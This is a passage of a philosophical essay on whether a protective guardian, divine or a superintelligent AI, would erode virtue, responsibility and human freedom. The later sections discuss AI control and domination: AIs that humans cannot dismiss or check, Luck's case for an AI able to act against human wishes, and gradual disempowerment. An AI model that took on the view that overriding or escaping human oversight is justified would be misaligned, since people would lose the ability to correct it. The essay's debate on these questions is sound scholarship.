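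The idea is more plausible for good choices, since a nurse could not save a patient in a world without danger. But some important choices involve no danger. Lewis describes a splendid painting that has slowly become covered in dirt and is now splendid in a different way. Cleaning it would destroy its present beauty, while leaving it dirty would keep the original hidden. A guardian could not make this choice trivial by preventing a bad outcome, because neither option has one.

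Lewis's example also shows that people can show good character even when they lack the responsibility they think they have. Suppose a man dives into a freezing river to save a child, who turns out to be a realistic doll. He is as brave as if the child had been real, because his courage depended on what he believed, but he was not responsible for a life because there was none to save. A hidden guardian could therefore preserve people's courage, but only by misleading them about how much depended on them. If everyone knew about the guardian, they would not be misled, but they would have few chances to be brave.

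### Would people stop helping?

Many philosophers think that God, if he exists, prevents all "gratuitous" evil, which roughly means any evil he knows he could prevent in a way that would make the world better overall. Hasker has argued since 1992 that people who knew this would have less reason to avoid hurting others, because any harm that God let through would be for the best. He thinks they would also have less reason to develop the foresight and compassion that natural disasters call for. Kraay examines this argument in detail in *Theism, Pro-Theism, Hasker, and Gratuitous Evil*.

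This is close to moral hazard, but the guarantee resembles insurance more than prevention because harm still happens and people believe that something will make up for it. Unlike in ordinary insurance, the careless person is relying on a guarantee about someone else's suffering.

William Rowe, a philosopher of religion, replied that God could keep his policy secret. Hasker considers this a massive deception, unworthy of God. Kraay is not convinced that the deception would be wrong if it prevented so much harm. He objects instead that anyone who thinks God would hide the policy can no longer reasonably claim to know that God has it.

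Kraay objects more strongly to Hasker's prediction that believing God prevents all gratuitous evil would weaken people's moral motivation. Many believers already think this about God, yet they still feel bound by moral duties and act on them. Hasker's explanation was that they had not noticed the tension between their beliefs. Kraay answers that this doesn't matter, because their motivation hasn't weakened as Hasker predicted. Some believers have become passive, as Hasker points out, so the dispute is about how many people would change and by how much. Kraay suspects that an experiment to find out would be very hard to design. He also asks why God would not simply have given people stronger moral motivation.

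The behavior of believers is only weak evidence of how people would act under a visible guardian, because believers trust in protection they cannot see while hearing news of terrible suffering every day. People who had watched a guardian catch every falling child would have much better evidence that their help was unnecessary. Drivers respond more to brakes they can feel than to airbags they never notice, and people might likewise respond more to a guardian they could see.

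### The moral kindergarten

James Sterba, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, argued in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) that a good God would have to prevent the worst effects of wrongdoing whenever he could do so easily and without violating anyone's rights. In Sterba's view, God could still permit lesser harms, much as a just state stops assaults but leaves people free to be rude.

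Hasker points out that this principle requires little of human beings, because they can seldom prevent terrible harm easily, but a great deal of God, for whom almost everything is easy. He also thinks that people would largely stop protecting one another if they learned they could count on God to do it.

Sterba answers with a story about a bystander. The bystander once tried to prevent something terrible and was about to fail when God stepped in and prevented all of the harm. Later he sees kidnappers pulling a small boy into a car. He could scream or pull the boy away, but he does nothing because he reasons that God will deal with it. Many miles away, a police patrol stops the car for a broken tail light and frees the boy, who is terrified but alive. The bystander gradually learns that if he tries to help and falls short, God will prevent the rest of the harm, but if he does not try, God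 will prevent only the worst of it.

Sterba's God works like an insurer with a deductible, since he leaves some harm unprevented and that harm gives people a reason to act. He offers better terms than most insurers because he can see when someone tried to help and give full protection in those cases.

Hasker doubts that the bystander could easily have stopped an abduction, which may take only seconds and involve armed men. Even if the bystander could, Hasker thinks the remaining harm would be so much smaller that people would have much less reason to act. "God would be running a sort of moral kindergarten", he writes, in which people built their characters by arguing over Lego and an adult stepped in before anyone got hurt. He adds that the comparison may be unfair to kindergartens, because they prepare children for a life without constant supervision, which people in Sterba's world would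 never have.

A made-up example shows how much the deductible can affect a bystander's choice. Suppose the abduction would do the boy 100 units of harm if nobody stopped it, and 10 if God stepped in later. Screaming would save the boy completely but would cause the bystander 2 units of fear and embarrassment. Whether the bystander screams depends on how much he cares about the boy's suffering compared with his own.

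| Weight he gives the boy's suffering | Helps if there is no God | Helps if God leaves 10 units | Harm God must leave to make him help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Yes | Yes | More than 4 |
| 10% | Yes | No | More than 20 |
| 3% | Yes | No | More than 67 |
| 1% | No | No | More than 200 |

The small deductible motivates only people who already care a lot. To motivate someone who cares less, God would have to let the boy suffer more, and even the full harm of 100 would not move the most callous bystander. Hasker is therefore right that Sterba's God would weaken many people's motivation, though not everyone's.

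### Who pays the deductible

An insured owner who skips her wiring inspection pays the deductible herself if the house burns down, but in Sterba's story it is the boy who suffers when the bystander fails to take care. This looks unfair, and the unfairness is hard to remove as long as the boy's suffering gives the bystander his reason to act.

Hasker puts the problem in terms of rights. Sterba's principle covers "significant" and especially "horrendous" harm, so the victim must have a right to protection from harm above some threshold. God violates the boy's rights if he does not prevent harm above that threshold, but if he leaves only lesser harm for the bystander to prevent, little depends on what the bystander does.

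In the passage that Hasker quotes, Sterba says the remaining harm is not really a significant evil, which is hard to believe of a kidnapped child's terror. He later called it significant but not horrendous. His own principle seems to require God to prevent significant harm, and he accepts that God should arguably do so. He adds that a world in which God prevented only the horrendous harms would still be much better than ours. This may be enough for his argument that no good God exists, but it does not make the arrangement fair to the boy.

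Another of Sterba's principles makes the difficulty worse. Reichenbach (2021) explains in *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* that it forbids God to let one person suffer serious harm just to provide others with goods that they would morally prefer not to have. For example, God may not let somebody become a victim just so that someone else can help them. If the boy's terror is a serious harm, allowing it for the sake of the bystander's character seems to break this rule.

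Wielenberg's *Sterba's Logical Argument from Evil and the God Who Walks Away from Omelas* (2022) takes its title from a story by Ursula Le Guin about a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. Wielenberg does not find Sterba's argument decisive as it stands, but he develops a revised version that he thinks believers can answer only by accepting something deeply at odds with ordinary morality. Sterba was still answering critics in *Forty Contributors* (2023).

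God could make the deductible fairer by rescuing the boy completely and fining any bystander who doesn't scream. A fine of 3 units would persuade every bystander in the table to scream, because it exceeds the 2-unit burden of screaming. Some countries, including France and Germany, already punish people who fail to help in an emergency. Someone who helps only to avoid a fine shows little concern for the boy, but this arrangement does not use a child's suffering to improve an adult.

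God could also leave reckless people to suffer the consequences of their own acts. Hasker argues that a dictator who starts a war of aggression, loses it and finds an angry mob around his palace has no right to have God carry him off to a life of luxury. Sterba agrees, although the two disagree about how this affects Sterba's principle. With a reckless driver, God would protect every pedestrian but let the driver break his own leg. This is fairer than letting the boy suffer, but if pedestrians are already safe, the broken leg teaches the driver only to avoid injuring himself.

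### Which harms count as serious

A guardian that stops only serious harm needs a rough idea of what is serious. Reichenbach argues that this depends on what people are used to. A pain that scores 8 out of 10 is very significant to people whose pains usually score 3, but a pain that scores 1 might seem terrible to people who normally feel none. Each time God removed the worst harms, the next worst would seem serious, and Sterba's principle would eventually require him to remove all harm.

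*Sterba's Problem of Evil vs. Sterba's Problem of Specificity* compares the difficulty to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Similarly, as harms become less severe, no single step seems to mark the point at which God may stop helping.

The lack of a sharp line is less damaging than it sounds. Kraay repeats another philosopher's observation that you can know there is far too much mashed potato for four people without knowing the right amount. He adds that a parent may let her daughter skin her knees while learning to ride a bicycle, but should not let her suffer far more than the lesson requires.

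Reichenbach's point about changing standards is partly right. Someone might be very upset about a stubbed toe if it were the worst thing that had ever happened to her, but it would still do her less harm than a broken back. If people do adjust in this way, that also weakens Hick's argument, because those who grew up in a safer world might need real courage for things that hardly frighten us, as a small child does on her first visit to a high diving board.

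### Could a good guardian withhold help?

Another problem with the deductible is that a good guardian might be unable to go through with it. Pittard's *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle* compares God's position to a puzzle devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a while. The money would arrive tomorrow morning, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, whether or not you were paid. You know this already, so it seems you cannot rationally form the intention at midnight.

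In one of Pittard's cases, Lola crosses a bridge over a deep gorge and notices a rotten plank. She thinks about telling a park ranger, but she is hungry and there isn't one nearby, so she goes to dinner. The next day a boy called Cyril steps on the plank. God's reason for not intervening was to let Lola be responsible for Cyril's safety. But Lola has already failed, so letting Cyril fall would no longer serve that purpose, and a good and rational God would save him. If God was always going to save him, Cyril's life never depended on Lola.

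An insurer saves money every time it enforces a deductible, so it doesn't have this problem. A guardian that cares about Cyril and can rescue him without sacrificing anything gains nothing by letting him fall. In the Samaritan's dilemma, the helper had no reason to refuse a rescue that required no sacrifice. Here, the lack of sacrifice also makes it hard for the guardian to give people any responsibility at all.

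Pittard considers several ways God might commit to not intervening. God could make himself unable to intervene, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast, but it is unclear whether an all-powerful being can do that. God could also promise not to intervene, but no good person would hold him to the promise once Cyril was falling. A guardian built by people might be easier to restrict, though its builders would face the same temptation to override the restriction.

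Saving Cyril might also teach Lola that her carelessness does no harm, and she might then be careless again when someone's life really depended on her. This version is the closest to moral hazard, and Pittard finds three faults in it. It assumes that God will not intervene on that later occasion, which is what needs explaining. It also implies that once Lola had walked away, it was better for Cyril to die than to step over the plank by luck, because his escape would teach her the same bad lesson. Finally, on this account God could give people responsibility only where the false lesson would be worse than the harm.

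Pittard's preferred solution depends on God facing such choices repeatedly. Withholding help may be rational even though it does no good in this case, if it is part of a policy that makes responsibility possible in many others. Pittard concedes that this solution fails under causal decision theory, the standard view that people should judge acts by what they cause, but he argues that this view mishandles repeated cases. A guardian might therefore be able to keep a deductible, leaving some harm unprevented, but only if a disputed theory of rational choice is correct.

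### Virtues that do not need danger

Hick was right that courage needs danger, or at least the belief in it, but honesty, patience and generosity do not. A manager can admit a mistake when a lie would have saved her from embarrassment, a father can stay patient while his son reads the same page for the fifth time, and someone can give up a free evening to sit with a lonely friend. No one is in danger, and these people are virtuous because they accept some burden or resist some temptation. A guardian that prevented every catastrophe would not remove these burdens and temptations.

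Some forms of courage would survive too. A woman who tells her friends that they are treating someone badly may lose those friends. The guardian could protect her from this only by controlling how they reacted, which would leave them less free than they are now.

Hick could answer that a perfect guardian would also remove these consequences, along with loneliness and embarrassment. His argument then concerns a world without any difficulty, and it is much stronger against such a world than against one that is only safe.

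Heaven raises a similar puzzle for believers, who usually imagine it as a place without danger where everyone is as good as people can be. Tamburro (2014), in *The Free Actions of Glorified Saints*, asks how believers can hold both that God cannot prevent sin without destroying free will and that in heaven he prevents sin while leaving free will intact. One common answer is that the saints can no longer bring themselves to do wrong, but still count as free because they formed their characters through free choices on earth.

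If this answer is right, danger might be necessary only for a while, as a kind of training. The first people to live under a perfect guardian would be like the saints, having formed their characters in a harder world. Their grandchildren would be more like people who died as babies, who never had the chance to form a character on earth. Many Christians believe those babies also go to heaven. If they do, either God can make them good in some other way, or heaven contains people who never became virtuous.

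God is a further difficulty for the view that virtue requires danger. Believers think he is perfectly good, though he has never been at risk and did not have to develop his character. Aristotle thought it absurd to imagine the gods performing brave acts, since nothing threatens them, and he did not think less of them for it. Human beings might still need danger to become good, but that is a claim about human psychology and needs evidence.

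It is also unclear how much courage is worth to someone who never uses it. Internet Infidels' *A Response to Clement Dore's Soul-Making Theodicy* explains that theodicies like Hick's value the disposition to act well for its own sake. This view has some appeal. You might reasonably think better of a neighbour who would run into a burning building to save you than of one who would not, even if you were sure that your house would never catch fire.

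But the value of unused courage does not seem large enough to justify much suffering. If parents could make their children braver only by accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance that each child would drown, hardly any would agree, and they would have even less reason to agree if the children would never face danger again.

### Adversity and later resilience

Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people who have been through some hardship cope better afterwards. Seery, Holman and Silver (2010), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, surveyed 2,398 American adults several times between 2001 and 2004. They asked about 37 kinds of bad event, including assault, serious illness, divorce and the death of a parent, and counted up to four instances of each. They then measured people's distress, life satisfaction, symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and how far their health interfered with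 work and social life.

On average, people who had been through more bad events in their lives did worse on all four measures. But those with two to four tended to do best, and the 8.1% who reported none did somewhat worse. People with some earlier adversity were also the least affected by recent misfortunes.

The survey compared different people, so it cannot show that adversity made anyone stronger. People with no bad events might have differed in other ways. Seery and colleagues found that they were no younger or more isolated than people with a few events. They were less conscientious and less emotionally stable than people with two to four events, but adjusting for personality did not change the main result. The main analysis used scores adjusted to reduce the influence of extreme answers. When Seery and colleagues used the original scores instead, the advantage of some adversity over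 none was no longer statistically significant for distress. Only about 190 people reported no events, and some of them may have forgotten events or chosen not to mention them.

Later research is divided. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* describes laboratory work in which people who had experienced moderate adversity reported less intense pain from cold and had a healthier physical response to a stressful test. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans*, a review of research on humans and other animals, concludes that the evidence is stronger for a curve than for a straight line.

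Several other studies found no benefit from moderate adversity. In *Introducing two types of psychological resilience*, people with more stressful events had more anxiety and depression (a correlation of 0.33) and were less satisfied with their lives (−0.31), and a curve fit the data no better than a straight line. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* also tested for a benefit and found none. In Finland, *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age* linked more childhood adversity with less resilience later. *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity* describes one study in which teenagers whose parents were under moderate stress had the fewest emotional problems at the time, but the pattern did not hold for how the teenagers did later. A broad review, *Resilience in Children*, reports that children who have faced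 more adversity generally have more problems.

*Steeling or Sensitizing?* gives better evidence about cause because it separates changes in one person's life from differences between people. It followed older adults and found that as they went through more bad events, later ones tended to affect them less. Hardship may therefore toughen people slightly, but new misfortunes still made them more depressed, and the study found no ideal amount of adversity.

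None of this supports keeping the world as dangerous as it is. The median person in the survey by Seery and colleagues had been through seven bad events, well above the two to four associated with the best outcomes. If the curve reflects cause and effect, most people would benefit from a guardian that prevented about half of their misfortunes. The evidence is much weaker for a guardian that prevented all of them, because even people in the survey who had never suffered a serious misfortune knew that they might. Resilience is useful mainly when something goes wrong, so people would need less of it under a reliable guardian.

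The studies also measured mental health, which is different from virtue. A person can be calm and satisfied without being brave or kind, and the studies didn't test whether participants would help a stranger.

Experiments on monkeys hint at what might replace danger. Seery and colleagues cite experiments in which young monkeys exposed to occasional stress coped better with new stress than monkeys exposed to none. In another experiment, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their own food and water later showed less fear and explored more than monkeys that could not. These monkeys had learned that their actions had an effect, though nothing had threatened them. A guardian could let people learn the same thing without leaving anyone in danger.

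## Independence, and a guardian that stops only catastrophes

The infant monkeys that controlled their own food and water could do so only as long as the experimenters let them. People under a guardian might likewise run their own lives and see that their choices mattered, but only because something far more powerful allowed it.

Losing independence can mean several things. Suppose a widow asks her son to help with her money. If he stops her from buying a car, he interferes with her choice. If he could block any purchase but never does, she buys what she likes, but only because he lets her. And if she forgets how to pay her bills, she can no longer manage alone, even if she could dismiss him tomorrow. Each can happen without the others. For example, a bank that blocks suspicious payments interferes with her but has little power over her if she chose that rule and can cancel it.

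A guardian that acted only to stop disasters might hardly ever interfere with anyone. But the power it held in reserve and people's growing dependence on the guardian would be harder to avoid.

### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, calls power like the son's domination. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), he traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind, permissive master was still a slave. An agent dominates you if it can interfere more or less at will in your choices, for instance by removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving you about it. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to, so that she says what she likes only with the employer's permission.

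*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas like Pettit's to AI, explains that people who live at somebody else's mercy are unfree even if nobody gets in their way, though most people would think themselves free in that case. Pettit objects to this kind of power only when it threatens what he calls basic liberties, such as speaking freely, moving house or managing your own affairs. He also doesn't equate being free from domination with being self-sufficient, so the widow who has forgotten how to pay her bills can still be free in his sense if she can easily dismiss her son.

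*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A friendly AI might consult people and do only what they wanted, but they would have no way to stop it if it stopped doing so. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow therefore thinks that concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence, even a friendly one.

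If he is right, making the guardian more reliable does not reduce its domination of people. Total harm falls to zero when the failure rate does, but domination depends on what the guardian could do if it chose to. A perfect guardian might even dominate people more completely than a flawed one, because it would have fewer weaknesses for them to exploit.

Protection does not always bring this kind of power. Pettit discusses lifesavers who patrol a beach with set plans for helping swimmers in trouble. They would dominate the swimmers only if they had some further power, such as unlimited discretion over who was fit to swim. A superintelligence is different because an AI that could stop every catastrophe could presumably stop almost anything else.

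### A guardian that could never want to hurt us

A sprinkler cannot dominate anyone, because it has no will. Perhaps a guardian that was unable to want to misuse its power could not dominate anyone either. Sparrow thinks it is not enough that an AI never wants to harm people, since it could still harm them if it wanted to. A design that made such a desire impossible would preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose it on a superintelligence. He also questions whether a machine with such limits would really be an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the designers had misunderstood what was good for people.

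Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks the doubt about agency goes too far. You probably could not make yourself want to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent. Luck also points out that Sparrow's reasons for thinking a friendly AI would dominate us apply equally to God. Anyone who accepts those reasons should apparently hope that God does not exist. Some atheists hope that, but many people would take this conclusion as a sign that the argument is mistaken.

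In a recent paper, Pettit distinguishes an agent that already has power over you from the mere chance that such an agent might appear. Ten neighbours who could overpower you as a gang do not dominate you unless they form one. Someone who already has that power does dominate you, even if he is very unlikely to turn hostile. By this standard, people would be entirely in a guardian's power even if it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of turning on them.

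This argument is convincing for human masters, whose kindness can depend on their mood, but less convincing for a guardian whose kindness is completely reliable. If nothing could ever lead the guardian to misuse its power, it is hard to say what people would lack apart from that power.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who would force a man to act in a certain way if he hesitated, but never has to, because the man does it of his own accord. The unused threat does not make the man any less responsible for what he did. This raises the question of why people should mind losing a veto over an AI if they would never have used it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on why the power goes unused. People who keep a veto and don't use it because they are satisfied are still in control. If they have lost it and the AI happens to do what they would have wanted,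 they owe the result to the AI. The paper leaves open whether this control is valuable in itself or only as insurance. It also notes that people with a veto they could use at any time and for any reason would dominate the AI, if an AI can be dominated.

In practice, nobody could watch a guardian long enough to be sure its motives were fixed. People would therefore be trusting a power they could not check, which is the situation Sparrow describes.

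### Agreeing to be ruled

Even if people voted for a guardian, their consent would not limit what it could do later, just as a man who freely signs himself into slavery is still a slave. On Pettit's view, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they can keep controlling it, for example through elections, courts and protests. If it decides to build a prison near a citizen's home, she should have good reason to think this was tough luck rather than a sign that the authorities were hostile to her.

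A right to leave might also help. Pettit counts forcing people to stay as one way a state can dominate them. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who disagrees with much of Pettit's theory, thinks unequal power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it. But a guardian that stops every catastrophe has to act everywhere, so people couldn't escape it by moving to another country and would need to be able to dismiss it.

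Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an arrangement meant to make this possible. A superintelligence has one limited task, such as watching for threats to human survival. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must periodically renew its authority. Even assuming that the AI at least tries to do its job, Rost concludes that people would be under its domination, and that better institutions could not solve this without new political theory.

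Rost's reason is that the usual checks would weaken together. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether it meets its inflation target, question its governors and replace them. Every check on a superintelligence would depend on people being able to judge its performance, so if they couldn't, all the checks could fail at once. He may be too pessimistic about simple results, since anyone could tell whether a pandemic had happened, though people might not be able to tell whether one would have happened without the guardian.

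### Whether safety is worth the price

Sparrow accepts that some circumstances might justify becoming an AI's pet, although he regards it as a threat. An obvious candidate would be a situation in which humanity was otherwise certain to go extinct, since dead people have no freedom to protect.

Luck goes further and argues that some domination would be good. He imagines that technology makes humanity so decadent that it decides to destroy alien civilisations to protect its luxury. Luck thinks it would clearly be better to have an AI that can act against human interests and stops this than one that cannot. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while something can still stop us for the right reasons. He compares this power to the power parents need over their children, although he does not claim that adults are like children. He is not confident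 that a real AI would be the right kind of agent to have it.

The example shows that people sometimes need to be stopped, but stopping them doesn't usually require a power beyond anyone's control. A court can stop a crime and still answer to the public. Luck's case is harder because all of humanity is going wrong at once, so nobody else can intervene. How much domination his argument justifies therefore depends on how likely such a case is.

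People are not free from domination now, either. A handful of leaders could kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons, and most of those people have no say in whether the weapons are used. A guardian that disabled the weapons would remove this power from the leaders but gain a great deal of its own. Somebody in a small country, with no influence over any of those leaders, might be better off with the guardian.

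The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold worry about how a safe AI might use its power in ordinary life. They argue that a superintelligence would have to be morally better than people to be safe, since people do terrible things to one another and easily ignore the suffering of strangers. But such an AI might take away people's freedom to favour their own group. Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to do wrong can be progress, as it was when countries banned slavery, but they ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where we may not even notice the fences. They see a small version of the problem in hospitals, where an AI might divide a health system's resources more fairly than people do, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

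### Losing control without a master

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever seized power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did nearly all of the work, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another. A company that no longer needed many workers could spend its profits on lobbying for laws that made it easier to replace the rest. Each step might make sense to the people taking it, because anyone who refused would fall behind competitors.

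This argument concerns people who can no longer manage alone, but it also shows how dependence can turn into domination. The widow has the right to dismiss her son, but she will hesitate to use it if nobody else can pay her bills. Similarly, people who lost their competence could keep the legal right to switch off an AI but depend on it too much to use that right.

People may keep their influence after others stop needing their work. Most pensioners have left work, for example, yet many governments are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners can vote, and they have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, much more would depend on whether votes still controlled the government.

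### Hinton's artificial mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has proposed giving up the idea that people should be in charge of AI. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his suggestion that companies give AI "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a baby controlling its mother is the only familiar example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he also told a conference in Toronto that AIs should care more about us than about themselves.

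TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton explaining that he prefers mothers to assistants because you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". On Pettit's account, this inability to dismiss the guardian makes the arrangement a form of domination. A baby's crying influences its mother only because she cares, and the baby has no way to make her care. Most human mothers also expect their children to grow up and leave home. The humans in Hinton's analogy might never do so unless the AI helped them become more capable.

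Hinton most recently set out the idea in detail on 20 October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, contrasts this motherly AI with a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owners. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which also relies on EFE, Hinton questioned whether concern for people would survive in a system that could rewrite its own code, and he urged developers to build in concern that lasts. He told *The Telegraph* that "if we don't do that, we're toast".

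This is more a research goal than a method. In September, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted Hinton as saying that present AIs are mainly concerned with achieving the goals people give them, not with our well-being. In November, he told an interviewer that we were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

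A motherly AI might also protect people too much, saving them from every grazed knee as well as every war. A good guardian may struggle to withhold a rescue that requires no sacrifice, and one that loved people as a mother loves her babies would probably find this harder.

### Leaving the small dangers alone

A catastrophe-only guardian would stop disasters above some threshold and leave people to deal with smaller harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, suggested something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and guessed that they would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing humanity's work or deciding its future.

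Yudkowsky later explained why people might want to keep that work. In *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), he observed that hunter-gatherers made their own bows and baskets, while people now rely on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he suggested that a superintelligence might improve the background rules of the world instead of arranging each person's life. People could learn those rules and make their own plans around them, which they couldn't do if the AI decided how every plan turned out.

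Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2012 to delay the arrival of much more powerful machines until people understood them better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control many robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies and avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

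Goertzel wanted his Nanny to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity as well as stop catastrophes. It would respect the majority because its designers had given it that goal, so people would still depend on its goodwill, and a minority would have even less protection. People would not govern themselves after its term ended either, because another AI would succeed it.

A guardian that prevented only catastrophes would leave most everyday skill and virtue intact. People would still have to cross roads carefully, treat illnesses and comfort their friends, and firefighters would still need courage. The loss of self-government would be more serious. People could run their schools and hospitals, but the guardian would have the final say on wars and dangerous technologies, which are among the most important things governments decide.

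Pettit's example of lifesavers suggests one way to limit this loss. He distinguishes groups that can only follow a fixed set of plans from those that can make new ones. A guardian with a short list of permitted actions, such as deflecting asteroids and containing new viruses, would have little power over the rest of life. But it could not stop a disaster that nobody foresaw when writing the list. A guardian that could prevent more kinds of catastrophe would be harder to restrict.

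### When the bigger risk costs less

A catastrophe-only guardian also creates an incentive problem. Suppose a village can maintain its dam for 10 a year. If it neglects the dam, the dam has a 10% chance each year of bursting and doing 1,000 of damage. The table shows what each choice costs the village in an average year.

| What the guardian does | Maintaining the dam | Neglecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
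| Nothing | 10 | 100 |
| Prevents losses above 100 entirely | 10 | 0 |
| Caps losses at 100 | 10 | 10 |

Without a guardian, maintaining the dam is clearly worthwhile. If the guardian prevents large losses entirely, neglect costs the village nothing and maintenance looks worse. If the guardian lets the first 100 of damage happen and stops the rest, both choices cost 10 on average. Villagers who disliked uncertainty would then probably maintain the dam.

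As with the wiring inspections, neglect might be the better choice if the guardian is reliable and helping takes it little effort. But the guardian was supposed to leave small problems alone so that people would keep looking after themselves, and if it prevents every catastrophe, they gain by letting small problems grow. The villagers have to deal with a leak that will do 90 of damage, but if they wait until it threatens to do 110, the guardian will deal with it for them. Eventually, they might no longer know how to repair a dam.

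If 1,000 villages each neglected a dam in this way, about 100 of the dams would burst in a year when the guardian stopped working. They would do 100,000 of damage, while maintaining all 1,000 dams would have cost 10,000.

Capping losses works in the example only because a burst is fairly likely. In the next table, the average loss without a guardian is still 100 and being careful still costs 10, but the disaster is rarer and larger.

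| Chance of disaster | Loss without a guardian | Average cost of neglect if losses stop at 100 | Cap needed to make neglect cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

A fixed cap therefore gives people the least incentive to be careful about rare, enormous disasters, which are the main reason for having a guardian. Raising the cap for larger disasters would solve this, but the guardian would have to allow a tenth of the harm from each one. In a pandemic that would otherwise kill 100 million people, it would have to let ten million die.

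The guardian could instead save the dam completely and charge the village 100 for each rescue. Neglect would again cost the village 10 on average, but there would be no flood. For the rarest disaster in the table, the charge would have to be 10,000, which the village might be unable to pay. The guardian could also order the village to maintain its dam. That would work well, but a guardian that inspected every dam, laboratory and power station would interfere in much of ordinary life.

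### Who sets the threshold

Somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. A guardian that used Cappelen and colleagues' figure of 10,000 deaths would let a bomb kill 9,000 people. It would also ignore more than a million road deaths a year, because each crash kills only a few people. If it added those deaths together, it would have to control driving, and the same reasoning would apply to smoking and alcohol. Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, might reasonably want a lower threshold than China.

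Gradual disempowerment could escape any threshold of this kind. People might lose control of their future through a series of sensible decisions, with no single event large enough to make the guardian intervene.

The guardian would also have to act before a disaster, so it would be applying the threshold to its own forecasts. Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion people. On average, that is 100,000 deaths, so the guardian forbids it. The experiment would almost certainly have gone well, and the researchers may have no way to check the estimate. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. If the forecasts depended on the second kind, the guardian could in effect decide which research, and perhaps which political movements, went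 ahead.

People would probably keep lowering any threshold they set. Rost expects constant pressure to give a superintelligence more to do, because it would be better than any human institution at almost every task. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths and a ferry sinks, killing all 900 people on board. The guardian could have saved them, and it would be hard to explain to their families why it did not. If voters halved the threshold after each such disaster, it would fall to about one death after ten votes. Each vote could be reasonable, but together they would lead to the complete protection that people had tried to avoid.

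A time limit might help. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military emergency. He could have held power for six months but resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that this system worked because a dictator lived among people who could judge and punish him, which would not be true of a superintelligence.

People would also need the skills to survive without the guardian, because otherwise they would have no real choice when voting on whether to keep it. This is a political reason to train people in those skills, even if the guardian fails too rarely for safety alone to justify the training.

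### Opting out

Some people might prefer to live without a guardian. Letting them refuse rescue is easy when the danger affects nobody else. A climber could sign a form asking the guardian not to save her if she fell. The guardian would have to be willing to let her die, but doctors already accept something similar when a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion.

Letting people refuse to have the guardian stop them is much harder. A village that opted out might decide to study dangerous viruses, and an accident there could kill people who had never agreed to the risk. So the guardian would have to keep watching the village and be ready to intervene. The villagers could give up its help but would still be subject to its power, so opting out would not free them from domination. Their children would be a further problem, since they would grow up without protection they had never refused.

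Opting out could also be unfair to the people who pay for the guardian. If the guardian deflected an asteroid, it would save the villagers whether or not they had helped pay for it. But the villagers might give something valuable in return, because they would still know how to repair dams, fight fires and treat the sick without help. If the guardian failed and the villagers survived, other people might need them as teachers.
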